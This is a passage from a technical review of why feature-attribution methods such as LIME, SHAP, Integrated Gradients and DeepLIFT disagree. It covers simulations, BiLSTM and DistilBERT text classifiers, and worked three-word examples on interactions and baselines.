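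None of these comparisons can show which method is right, because nobody knows how much each feature truly contributes in a trained network. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, got around this by generating their own data. The outcome was a sum of separate effects,

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + β₁₂g(X₁₂) + noise

where the function g was linear, piecewise linear or had jumps. The true contribution of feature j is then βⱼg(xⱼ). They trained 200 networks per setting and, for each feature, computed Pearson's r between the true contributions and the attributed scores across 1,000 test inputs. In another experiment, they generated 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and checked how many of those 10 each method placed in its top 10.

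| Methods | Recovering the true contributions | Finding the features that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | poor, sometimes with the wrong sign | nearly perfect for linear effects, good for non-linear ones |
| Gradient×Input | good for linear effects, much worse for non-linear ones | weak, especially for non-linear effects |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (baseline = column means) | good | clearly weaker than Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP |
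| Deep-SHAP, Grad-SHAP | good, and best for weak effects | most reliable overall |

The gradient does badly on the first task because it measures sensitivity, which for a linear effect is the same for every input, while the true contribution changes with the feature's value. Not depending on that value helps on the second task, since the gradient stays near zero for an irrelevant feature and well away from zero for a relevant one. Gradient×Input can give a relevant feature a score near zero just because the feature's value is near zero.

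Preprocessing affected the results too. Most methods did well when Koenen and Wright rescaled each numerical column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable with raw values, or with columns divided by their largest absolute value, since zero was then no longer a typical value. Using the column means as the baseline fixed the problem. Coding categories as arbitrary integers caused a similar problem, but giving each category its own 0-or-1 column worked well.

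Other kinds of preprocessing may have less effect on the top-ranked features. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting numerical values into three bins shifted about 5% of SHAP's total attribution. This reordered features in the middle of the ranking but left the top features in place.

Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement, because the methods' scores were mostly proportional to the true effects. However, they measured this with a correlation that compares one feature's scores across many inputs and ignores any constant shift, so it can be high even when the rankings disagree. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2. For the input (0.5, 2.2), a zero baseline gives scores of (0.5, 2.2) and a baseline of averages gives (0.5, 0.2), so the top feature changes from x₂ to x₁. Yet across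 inputs, the two sets of scores for each feature correlate perfectly. On COMPAS, Koenen and Wright also found that, apart from the plain gradient methods, the scores for each feature were highly correlated between methods, but the rankings still disagreed.

The simulations also leave out correlated features and interactions, so they do not measure how much disagreement these would add. With standardised data, the networks explained 91% of the variance in the outcome for linear effects but only 60% for effects with jumps, so some of the apparent attribution error may come from the networks' imperfect fit. The comparison between methods still holds because all of them were applied to the same networks.

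Baselines may not fully explain the disagreement, even for simple models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied KernelSHAP and LIME to a model simple enough that each feature's exact importance over the whole dataset could be calculated. KernelSHAP's ranking reached a Kendall's tau of 0.87 with the exact ranking. LIME found roughly six of the ten most important features, and its tau stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it used, so sampling noise cannot explain its error.

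### Does disagreement grow with the number of features?

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. They point out that the methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and more on AG News than on either tabular dataset. The image results fit this pattern, with high agreement when the features were a few regions and almost none when they were thousands of pixels.

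But each of these comparisons changes several things at once. AG News differs from the tables in its model, its type of data and the way gradient methods turn an embedding into one score. German Credit has only 1,000 applicants, compared with 4,937 defendants in COMPAS. The neural network trained on it was 70% accurate, about the same as a model that approved everyone, since 70% of the applicants are good risks. Attributions for such a network could be erratic for reasons unrelated to the dataset's 20 columns. Hwang and colleagues found that on small datasets such as German Credit, retraining the model with a new random seed generally changed the SHAP attributions more than rerunning SHAP did.

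Correlated features are another confound, since larger tables often contain columns with overlapping information. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that methods can disagree about correlated features when they fill in absent features differently, even if the model has no interactions.

Controlled experiments provide better evidence. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) applied five attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, to 2,000 generated formulas in which each feature's contribution was known. The errors grew with the number of features. LIME failed to explain many of the formulas, and the larger ones it could explain were simpler, which is the only reason it appears to be an exception. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) also tested five methods against known answers and found that quality fell as features were added, especially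 for LIME. Correlation between the features affected quality more than the choice of method did.

These experiments measure error, and two methods that make the same error still agree. But if LIME gets worse faster than the other methods, its disagreement with them should grow too. More features probably increase disagreement for at least some pairs of methods. The effect can't be uniform, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues found correlations of −0.14 and above 0.91 on the same network.

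### Does disagreement grow with model complexity?

The evidence that disagreement grows with model complexity is weaker. On both tabular datasets, Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for the logistic regression. They reason that a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one, as LIME tries to do, so different methods are more likely to go wrong in different ways. But logistic regression is a special case, because several of the methods give the same ranking on linear models by construction. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when moving from a linear model to a non-linear one, but it is little evidence that disagreement keeps growing as non-linear models get larger.

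Carmichael and Scheirer also used real data to compare generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth functions of the features, with neural networks restricted to the same additive structure. The table gives the cosine distance between each method's scores and the true contributions, after conversion to a common definition of contribution. A distance of 0 means that the scores have the right proportions, and 1 means that they point in an unrelated direction.

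| Dataset | LIME on GAM | LIME on network | SHAP on GAM | SHAP on network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.709 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 0.781 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit data | 0.949 | 0.193 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

SHAP is almost exactly right in every case, so LIME's error nearly equals its disagreement with SHAP. That disagreement was several times larger on the GAMs than on the neural networks, although one would expect the reverse if neural networks were generally harder to explain.

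Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP attributions often varied more between runs for neural models than for other models, but this depended on the dataset, and they caution that it does not show an effect of parameter count. Interactions between features are a more promising measure of complexity than parameter count. Carmichael and Scheirer found that errors on synthetic formulas grew with both the number of interactions and the number of features in each one. A large model with few interactions could therefore produce less disagreement than a small model with many.

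## Disagreement on transformer text classifiers

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, came closest to a controlled comparison of recurrent and transformer models. They trained DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, on the same five datasets and applied the same attribution methods to both. The BiLSTM had one layer and used attention weights to combine the positions into a single vector before classifying the text.

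For each dataset, they trained three copies of each model and explained 500 random test inputs with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. LIME used 1,000 perturbed copies of each text, and the methods that need a baseline used the padding token. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau over all tokens in an input.

The average tau was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. These averages leave out two pairs, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because the second method in each pair is a variant of the first. Averaging the published values separately for each dataset shows where the drop occurs:

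| Dataset | What the model predicts | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| IMDb | sentiment of a whole film review | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | the same | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quora | whether two questions are duplicates | 0.23 | 0.06 |

From the BiLSTM to DistilBERT, agreement fell by about 0.55 on the two review datasets. It fell by only 0.12 to 0.19 on the three datasets of text pairs, where it was already low on the BiLSTM. Neely and colleagues conclude that methods agree more on single texts than on pairs. This holds for the BiLSTM, where agreement averages 0.66 on single texts and 0.27 on pairs, but not for DistilBERT, where the averages are 0.10 and 0.11.

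Some individual comparisons changed even more:

| Methods | Dataset | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | SST-2 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | IMDb | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | SST-2 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but on DistilBERT their rankings of the tokens in the same sentence are almost unrelated. The term "SHAP values" therefore does little to specify a transformer's token ranking unless the report also names the approximation.

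The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across inputs. For random rankings of 19 tokens, about the length of an SST-2 sentence, the standard deviation is 0.17, so on a typical sentence the two methods agree about as well as random rankings do.

### Attention weights

Neely and colleagues also compared the five methods with attention, using raw weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT. The average tau was nearly the same on both models, at 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. In contrast, the five methods agreed with one another much less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM. On DistilBERT, they agreed slightly more with attention rollout than with one another.

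This does not make rollout a good explanation, because its scores do not depend on which class the model predicts. Its agreement with the other methods may therefore come from something unrelated to the prediction, such as a shared tendency to favour certain positions or kinds of token. The BiLSTM gives a more basic reason to doubt attention, because its accuracy barely depended on the attention weights. When Neely and colleagues forced all the weights to be equal, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

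### Follow-up studies

In 2022, Neely and colleagues published a longer version of the study, which reports the same correlations and adds standard deviations and an example from MNLI. In that example, the model has to judge whether "10,000 people still need our help" follows from a sentence about "many more who still need our help". The methods highlight different words, and the average tau is 0.05. Tau was just as low in the SST-2 example described earlier, even though the methods highlighted roughly the same words, so a tau near zero can reflect either a real disagreement or a trivial one.

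The longer paper also reports results for attention flow, which treats attention weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes how much can flow from each token to the output. Earlier work had argued that attention flow is a Shapley value. The tau between attention flow and Grad-SHAP was between 0.02 and 0.12, and the tau between attention flow and Deep-SHAP was between 0.12 and 0.23.

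The 2021 version recommended that practitioners run diagnostic tests of attribution quality, but the 2022 version recommends that they check whether explanations match human intuition for the use case, possibly alongside such tests. The newer advice carries the same risk as the intuitive choices made by participants in Krishna and colleagues' study.

Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021), in *Thermostat*, partly repeated the experiment on BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives. *Thermostat* is a public collection of more than 200,000 precomputed attributions. The tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.10 on MNLI and 0.03 on IMDb, compared with 0.18 and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Agreement was therefore low on BERT too, but these figures do not establish that it was lower than on DistilBERT, because the two studies computed tau differently. Feldhus and colleagues pooled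 the tokens of all texts into one list and computed a single tau, while Neely and colleagues computed one per text and averaged them. A pooled tau also depends on whether the two methods give larger scores to the same texts.

A visual example in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) fits the same pattern. It compares five methods' explanations of one SST-2 sentence that a BiLSTM and BERT both classified as positive. The methods mostly picked the same words in different orders on the BiLSTM, but usually picked different words on BERT.

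### Does the gap survive a change of measure?

Since Kendall's tau penalises reordering among unimportant tokens, the drop might just mean that transformers produce more near-ties. Jukić and colleagues computed both tau and Pearson's r on the same two kinds of model, which provides a check. They used four datasets of single texts and averaged over five training runs. Two of the datasets are new here. In SUBJ, the classifier labels a sentence about a film as subjective or objective, and in their version of TREC, it labels a question as being about a person or some other entity. They left out LIME because running it on the whole test sets would have taken too long.

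The fairest comparison in their results is between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. On the BiLSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical scores, so an average over all pairs of methods includes one perfect correlation and counts each other method's comparison with DeepLIFT twice.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, tau | DistilBERT, tau | BiLSTM, r | DistilBERT, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
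| SST-2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| TREC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| IMDb | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The methods also agree more on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT by Pearson's r, which averages 0.53 and 0.24 respectively, so reordering among unimportant tokens cannot explain most of the gap. On TREC, however, the gap is small with either measure, because the methods disagree on the BiLSTM too.

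The two studies differ sharply on the BiLSTM. For the same two methods, Neely and colleagues report a tau of 0.87 on SST-2 and 0.73 on IMDb, while Jukić and colleagues report 0.35 and 0.28. Both studies used the same architecture but different word embeddings, layer sizes and text cleaning, and it is unclear which of these differences matters. On DistilBERT the results nearly match, at 0.05 on SST-2 and 0.14 on IMDb for Neely and colleagues and 0.10 and 0.13 for Jukić and colleagues. The low agreement on DistilBERT is therefore well established, but the size of the drop from the BiLSTM to DistilBERT depends heavily on which study's BiLSTM is used.

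### Keeping the hidden states distinct

Jukić and colleagues suspected that the methods disagree because the model mixes information from different tokens. A token's hidden state, its vector inside the model, may come to represent the whole sentence instead of that token. To test this, they trained the model with a penalty that keeps the hidden states distinct. They tried two such penalties, each defined for a text with T tokens, hidden states hᵢ and input embeddings eᵢ.

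The conicity penalty is the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean hidden state h̄:

(1/T) Σ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

Reducing it spreads the hidden states out in different directions. The tying penalty is the average squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding of the same token:

(1/T) Σ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖²

Reducing this one keeps each hidden state close to the word it came from. For each model, Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that cost no more than three points of F1, a measure of accuracy, on validation data. The table gives Pearson's r averaged over all pairs of methods:

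| Dataset | BiLSTM | + conicity | + tying | DistilBERT | + conicity | + tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| IMDb | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement on every dataset for both models. On DistilBERT the average rose from 0.33 to 0.55, fairly close to the BiLSTM's 0.64 without a penalty. Conicity was less reliable. It made almost no difference to DistilBERT on SST-2 and TREC, and lowered r for the BiLSTM on IMDb.

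These results show that agreement depends on the trained model as well as on the methods. The methods can agree much more on one DistilBERT classifier than on another with nearly the same accuracy. But the results don't show that the rankings for the tied model are correct, or that those rankings describe the original model. If tying worked perfectly, each hidden state would equal its word embedding and carry no context, so the classifier would work more like a model that adds up evidence word by word. Attribution methods tend to agree on such models.

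### Easy inputs

One might expect methods to agree most on inputs that the model finds easy. Jukić and colleagues found the opposite. They recorded each model's predictions after each of five passes through the training data. They called an input easy if the model classified it correctly all five times, ambiguous if it did so two or three times, and hard if it never did. The average Pearson's r was:

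| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| SST-2 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| IMDb | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

These averages are close to the overall ones for DistilBERT, so they probably come from that model. Agreement was highest on ambiguous inputs in all four datasets, with or without tying. Tying raised agreement for every group.

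Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains many clues to the same answer. Small changes to the input would then hardly affect the prediction, leaving the methods little to measure. As evidence, they computed how sharply the model's summary of the text responds to changes in the embeddings. The response was weaker when the model was more confident (r = −0.39) and stronger when its predictions varied during training (r = 0.46). With tying, the second correlation almost vanished (r = 0.06).

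This is a version of the saturation problem. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, and easy inputs may differ from ambiguous ones in other ways, such as length. Even if the explanation is wrong, the finding is a problem for users, because a classifier that works well gets most of its inputs right with confidence, and the methods agree least on those predictions.

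### What could explain the drop

DistilBERT was more accurate than the BiLSTM on all five of Neely and colleagues' datasets (78% against 67% on MNLI, for example), so poor training can't explain why agreement was lower on DistilBERT.

Numerical error probably causes part of the drop. If Grad-SHAP uses the padding token as its only baseline, it estimates the same integral as Integrated Gradients, but from random points on the line between the baseline and the input. On SST-2, tau between the two methods was 0.97 on the BiLSTM but only 0.50 on DistilBERT, where the gradient presumably changes much more along that line. Tau between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP fell from 0.87 to 0.45.

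Suppose the differences within each of these pairs are pure noise, and that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would otherwise rank the tokens identically. A rough calculation then gives an expected tau of about 0.47 between the two methods on DistilBERT, using the standard formula for the effect of noise on a correlation after conversion to Pearson's r. The measured value is 0.05, so most of the disagreement must have another source.

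DeepLIFT itself is another suspect. Its original rules divide credit among inputs that a neuron adds up before applying a non-linear function. Self-attention instead multiplies activations by weights that also depend on the tokens, and the rules do not cover such products. Averaged over the five datasets, the pairs that involve DeepLIFT did lose the most:

| Methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
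| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |

But agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients, neither of which uses DeepLIFT's rules, also fell by more than half. Those rules were not a perfect fit for the BiLSTM either, because LSTM gates also multiply activations.

The padding baseline could also make the attributions less reliable. BERT-style models learn to ignore padding during pretraining, so an input made entirely of padding embeddings is unlike anything they have processed. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares padding with mask tokens as baselines for transformer classifiers, and warns that attributions are reliable only with a suitable baseline. However, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both used padding, so a difference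 in baselines can't explain why their agreement fell to 0.05. At most, an unnatural baseline could have magnified the differences in how the two methods get from the baseline to the input.

Comparisons with LIME are harder to interpret because LIME masks whole tokens, while Integrated Gradients moves their embeddings gradually towards padding. Sarpong and Commey propose four checks before calling a disagreement substantive: the methods should explain the same target score for the same features, treat absent features alike, use the same baseline, and each give a result that would change little with more computation. LIME and Integrated Gradients fail at least the second check on both models. This mismatch alone therefore does not explain why their agreement differs between the models, though it may matter more on a less linear model.

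Subword tokens may account for a smaller part of the disagreement. DistilBERT splits rare words into fragments, and two methods can give a word the same total score but assign it to different fragments. Adding up the scores within each word before ranking would remove this effect. The effect is probably small on film reviews, where most words are common enough to stay whole.

That leaves differences between the models themselves, which these experiments do not separate. DistilBERT has self-attention, but it also has six layers instead of one and about 67 million parameters instead of 13 million. Its layers were pretrained on large amounts of text, while the BiLSTM had only its word embeddings pretrained. Neither Neely and colleagues nor Jukić and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch or a BiLSTM with six layers, either of which would help to tell the effects of these differences apart.

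Tying raised agreement on DistilBERT without changing the architecture, pretraining, tokens or attribution methods, which is the best evidence that the model's internal computations affect agreement. The BiLSTM results on different tasks fit this explanation. Many film reviews can be classified by adding up positive and negative words, and the methods agreed well on them. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires comparing words across sentences, and the methods agreed much less on this task, even with the BiLSTM. The high agreement on the review datasets may therefore be unusual, as it was found on a model that behaved almost linearly.

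### Which methods change on a transformer?

A fall in agreement does not show whether all the methods became less accurate or only some of them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) offers a clue. It uses training data with artificial words that give away the label, and checks how highly each method ranks those words. In three of its nine settings, LIME placed the planted words at or near the top on both models, but the gradient methods did so only on the LSTM:

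| Method | Ranks on the LSTM | Ranks on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1, 2 | 12, 132, 48 |
| Gradient×Input | 1, 1, 1 | 17, 106, 33 |
| Integrated Gradients (padding baseline) | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 120, 3 |
| LIME | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

LIME used 3,000 perturbed copies of each text on BERT and 1,000 on the LSTM, which helps it somewhat on BERT. It also did much worse in some other settings, with ranks as low as 97 on BERT. Still, the results suggest that much of the new disagreement comes from the gradient methods.

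This would also explain why gradient methods generally agreed well on Krishna and colleagues' LSTM, while pairs that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient×Input agreed least on Kamp and colleagues' DistilBERT model. But gradient methods sometimes agree on transformers too. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that the plain gradient and Gradient×Input highlighted similar words in sentiment classification.

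### Larger and newer models

DistilBERT dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) tested an encoder with about 400 million parameters. The model sorts medical abstracts into five categories without any training on them. It predicts whether an abstract implies statements such as "disorder of the digestive system", then assigns the category whose statements fit best.

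They compared SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out, Gradient×Input and Attention×Gradient, which multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight. For each pair of methods, they computed the Jaccard index of the top 20 tokens. The average was 0.27, which means that two methods shared about 43% of their top tokens. This is far more than the 8% expected by chance for an abstract of 250 tokens, but still less than half. The 43% is approximate because some sets must have had fewer than 20 tokens, perhaps because repeated tokens count once. The paper reports a Jaccard index of 0.5 for one pair, which is impossible for two sets of exactly 20.

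These figures cannot be compared with those for DistilBERT, because a top-20 overlap and a tau over all tokens measure different things. The choice of k also matters, since setting it too high artificially raises agreement (*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, 2024). Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues say that k values of 50 and 100 added stopwords without substantially changing the comparison between methods.

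The first of their two conclusions is that methods from the same family agree more, since SHAP and LIME had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 and the two gradient-based methods 0.30. But leave-one-out is a perturbation method like SHAP and LIME, and its average index was only 0.25 with SHAP and 0.23 with LIME. When it is included, the three pairs of perturbation methods average 0.26, the same as pairs that mix perturbation and gradient methods.

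The second conclusion is that agreement rises with the model's performance:

| Category | Abstracts classified correctly | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms | 86% | 0.33 |
| Cardiovascular | 84% | 0.28 |
| Digestive | 77% | 0.30 |
| Nervous system | 75% | 0.24 |
| General conditions | 6% | 0.17 |

This seems to contradict Jukić and colleagues, who found less agreement on easy inputs. However, while the percentages describe 1,000 abstracts per category, each Jaccard figure comes from a single abstract, chosen because the model classified it correctly and it contained clear medical terms. A difference in Jaccard figures between two categories could therefore just reflect which abstracts were chosen. Jukić and colleagues used whole test sets, so their result deserves more weight, although it concerns a different model and different tasks.

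The methods can agree on a few obvious keywords even when the rest of their lists differ. All five put "metastatic" in the top 20 tokens for the neoplasm abstract and "liver" in the top 20 for the digestive one. But for the abstract on general conditions, no token appeared in all five lists.

Agreement can be much higher when the features are not tokens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 among Integrated Gradients, another gradient method and SHAP on SST-2. The methods were applied to a small network that predicts sentiment from 116 features of a sparse autoencoder, which represents a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features out of many. The methods may agree better because this small network does far less computation between features and output than a full transformer.

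For decoder models fine-tuned as classifiers, comparable figures on token rankings are hard to find. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports the nearest result. It ranks several written explanations of a language model's answer by how well they match the attributions. On 10,880 commonsense questions, the rankings based on LIME and on Integrated Gradients had the same top explanation about 20% of the time and shared about 60% of their top three. If each question had five explanations, random rankings would give the same percentages, so whether these figures show any agreement depends on the number of explanations ranked.

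## Why methods disagree about the same prediction

In a trained transformer, several causes of disagreement act at once. A formula with three features is small enough to work through by hand, so we can change one cause at a time and see whether the ranking of the features changes.

### Two examples with three words

Suppose that a model reads texts made of up to three words, a, b and c. Each letter is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The input contains all three words and the baseline contains none. In the first example, the target score is

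f = a + b − ab + 0.3c

Words a and b mean the same thing, like "superb" and "excellent" in a film review. Either one raises the target score by 1, and adding the other changes nothing. (A long prompt that repeats a fact in many places has the same structure.) Word c adds 0.3 whether or not the other words are present, so the full text scores 1.3.

Leave-one-out assigns 0 to word a, because the target score stays at 1.3 when a is removed and b remains. Word b gets 0 for the same reason, so c ranks first with 0.3. In the Shapley calculation, word a contributes 1 in the orders where it comes before b and 0 in the others, which averages to 0.5. Word b also gets 0.5, so c ranks last.

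In the second example, the target score is

f = ab + 0.6c

Here a and b have no effect alone but add 1 together, much as "not" and "bad" work in combination in "not bad". Leave-one-out gives each of them 1, because removing either word loses the whole joint effect. The Shapley value gives each 0.5, because it averages over every order in which the words can be added, and each word completes the pair in half of those orders. Word c gets 0.6 from both methods, so it ranks last with leave-one-out and first with Shapley values.

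The gradient gives the same scores as leave-one-out. At the input, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − b = 0 in the first example and b = 1 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value. On the line from the baseline to the input, all three variables equal α, so these derivatives become 1 − α and α, which both average 0.5 along the line.

| Method | a + b − ab + 0.3c | Top | ab + 0.6c | Top |
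|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0.3 | c | 1, 1, 0.6 | a and b |
| Gradient, Gradient×Input | 0, 0, 0.3 | c | 1, 1, 0.6 | a and b |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | a and b | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | c |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | a and b | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | c |

The usual families of methods do not predict which ones agree here. A gradient method agrees with a perturbation method in both examples, and the two gradient methods disagree with each other.

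LIME can agree with either Shapley values or leave-one-out about which words rank highest, depending on how much weight it gives to copies that resemble the full text, a setting that few users report. Suppose the weighting makes each word present with probability p, independently of the others. The fitted weight of a is then 1 − p in the first example and p in the second. At p = 0.5, LIME reproduces the Shapley values. At p = 0.9, it gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.6), which rank the same words highest as leave-one-out does.

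Joint effects change the ranking only when they are large compared with the gaps between the features. If the second formula were ab + tc, leave-one-out and the Shapley value would rank different words first only for t between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both rank a and b first, and above 1, both rank c first.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value match here only because both formulas are linear in each variable separately. If we replace ab + 0.6c with a²b + 0.6c, leave-one-out and the Shapley value do not change, because the two formulas are equal for every combination of zeros and ones. Integrated Gradients, however, now gives (0.67, 0.33, 0.6) and ranks a first. The difference comes entirely from values between 0 and 1. In a language model, those values correspond to blends of a token's embedding with the baseline's, which no real text contains. Two models could therefore give the same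 output on every text and still get different rankings from Integrated Gradients.

### Splitting a model into separate and joint effects

Functional decomposition makes the pattern in these examples general. It writes the target score as a constant, plus an effect of each feature alone, plus a joint effect of each pair, each triple and so on. One version, which Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, use, builds these terms up from the baseline. As before, v(S) is the target score when only the features in S have their real values. The term for S is

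f_S = v(S) − Σ f_T

where the sum runs over all smaller sets T inside S, including the empty one. In the first example, a and b each have a separate effect of 1. Together they also produce only 1, so their joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the second example, the separate effects of a and b are 0 and the joint effect is 1. These joint effects are the interactions.

A method that scores single features needs a rule for handling interactions between them, and *GRANITE* distinguishes three. A pure effect leaves interactions out, a partial effect splits each interaction equally among the features involved, and a full effect gives each of those features the whole interaction.

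| Rule | Method that follows it | a + b − ab + 0.3c | ab + 0.6c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | adding one feature to the baseline | 1, 1, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.6 |
| Partial | Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Full | leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0.3 | 1, 1, 0.6 |

When words are redundant, their interaction is negative, so leave-one-out, which counts all of it, gives the lowest scores. When words need each other, the interaction is positive and the order of the methods reverses. Because the direction of the difference depends on the words, no general adjustment of leave-one-out scores up or down could correct for it.

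Laberge and colleagues proved that if methods following these three rules give different scores with the same background data, the model must have interactions. The proof covers partial dependence (a pure effect), SHAP and permutation importance (a full effect). It does not cover the plain gradient, which ranked the features of 3x₁ + x₂ differently from the other methods even though that model has no interactions.

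Two earlier training experiments fit this account. Jukić and colleagues raised agreement by tying each hidden state to its own token, which limits how much tokens can interact. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes networks trained to make attribution methods agree, and Laberge and colleagues point out that those networks became more linear. But neither experiment measured interactions directly.

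### What takes the place of an absent feature

Even with a fixed rule for interactions, the ranking depends on what replaces an absent feature. In the first example, we could still use the Shapley value but fill in absent words from random training texts instead of leaving them out. If each of the three words appears in half of those texts, independently of the others, then three quarters of the texts already contain a or b, so adding either word often changes nothing. The scores for a, b and c fall from (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.125, 0.125, 0.15), and c moves from last place to first.

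Both attributions are correct, because one explains why the text scores higher than an empty text and the other explains why it scores higher than a typical one. An interaction also exists only relative to a baseline. If the baseline contains a, then b adds nothing to the score, and every method in the first table gives (0, 0, 0.3). The methods agree because the comparison no longer involves the redundancy.

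The choice is harder when features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey list three ways to define the target score without a feature: use one fixed baseline value, average over the feature's values in the data (the marginal version), or average only over values that fit the remaining features (the conditional version). They note that the marginal and conditional versions are the same only when features are independent. Words in a sentence depend heavily on each other. After "the film was not", the conditional version would fill the gap with plausible continuations, while the marginal version would insert words regardless of context.

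*GRANITE* uses a small model to keep this cause apart from interactions:

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ is a normal variable with mean 0, and X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ is normal with mean X₃ and variance 1, so it is correlated with X₃. The formula only adds X₃ and X₄ despite this correlation, and it multiplies X₁ and X₂ although they are independent.

For X₁, methods disagree because of the interaction. The pure effect of X₁ is 0, since X₂ is as likely to make the effect negative as positive, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. For X₃ and X₄, the pure and full effects match if both use the marginal version, but switching to the conditional version can reverse the ranking. When both features equal 1, the marginal version gives X₃ a score of 1 and X₄ a score of 2. In the conditional version, conditioning on X₃ = 1 also raises the expected value of X₄ from 0 to 1, which adds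 2, so X₃ gets 3. Conditioning on X₄ = 1 raises the expected value of X₃ only to 0.76, so X₄ gets 2.76. The conditional version therefore ranks X₃ first, although its coefficient in the model is half that of X₄.

Two theorems in the paper make this separation exact. If two methods treat absent features the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that include it. If they divide interactions among features the same way but one is marginal and the other conditional, the difference comes entirely from the gap between the marginal and conditional distributions. These results cover every disagreement as the paper defines it, but that definition includes only these two sources and leaves out sampling noise and the plain gradient.

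### Regions where methods agree

If interactions and correlations cause disagreement, one remedy is to explain the model separately in parts of the data where both are weak. In the model above, the product is just 3X₁ for inputs with X₂ = 1, so the pure and full effects of X₁ agree there. Similarly, splitting the data on X₃ weakens the correlation between X₃ and X₄ within each part.

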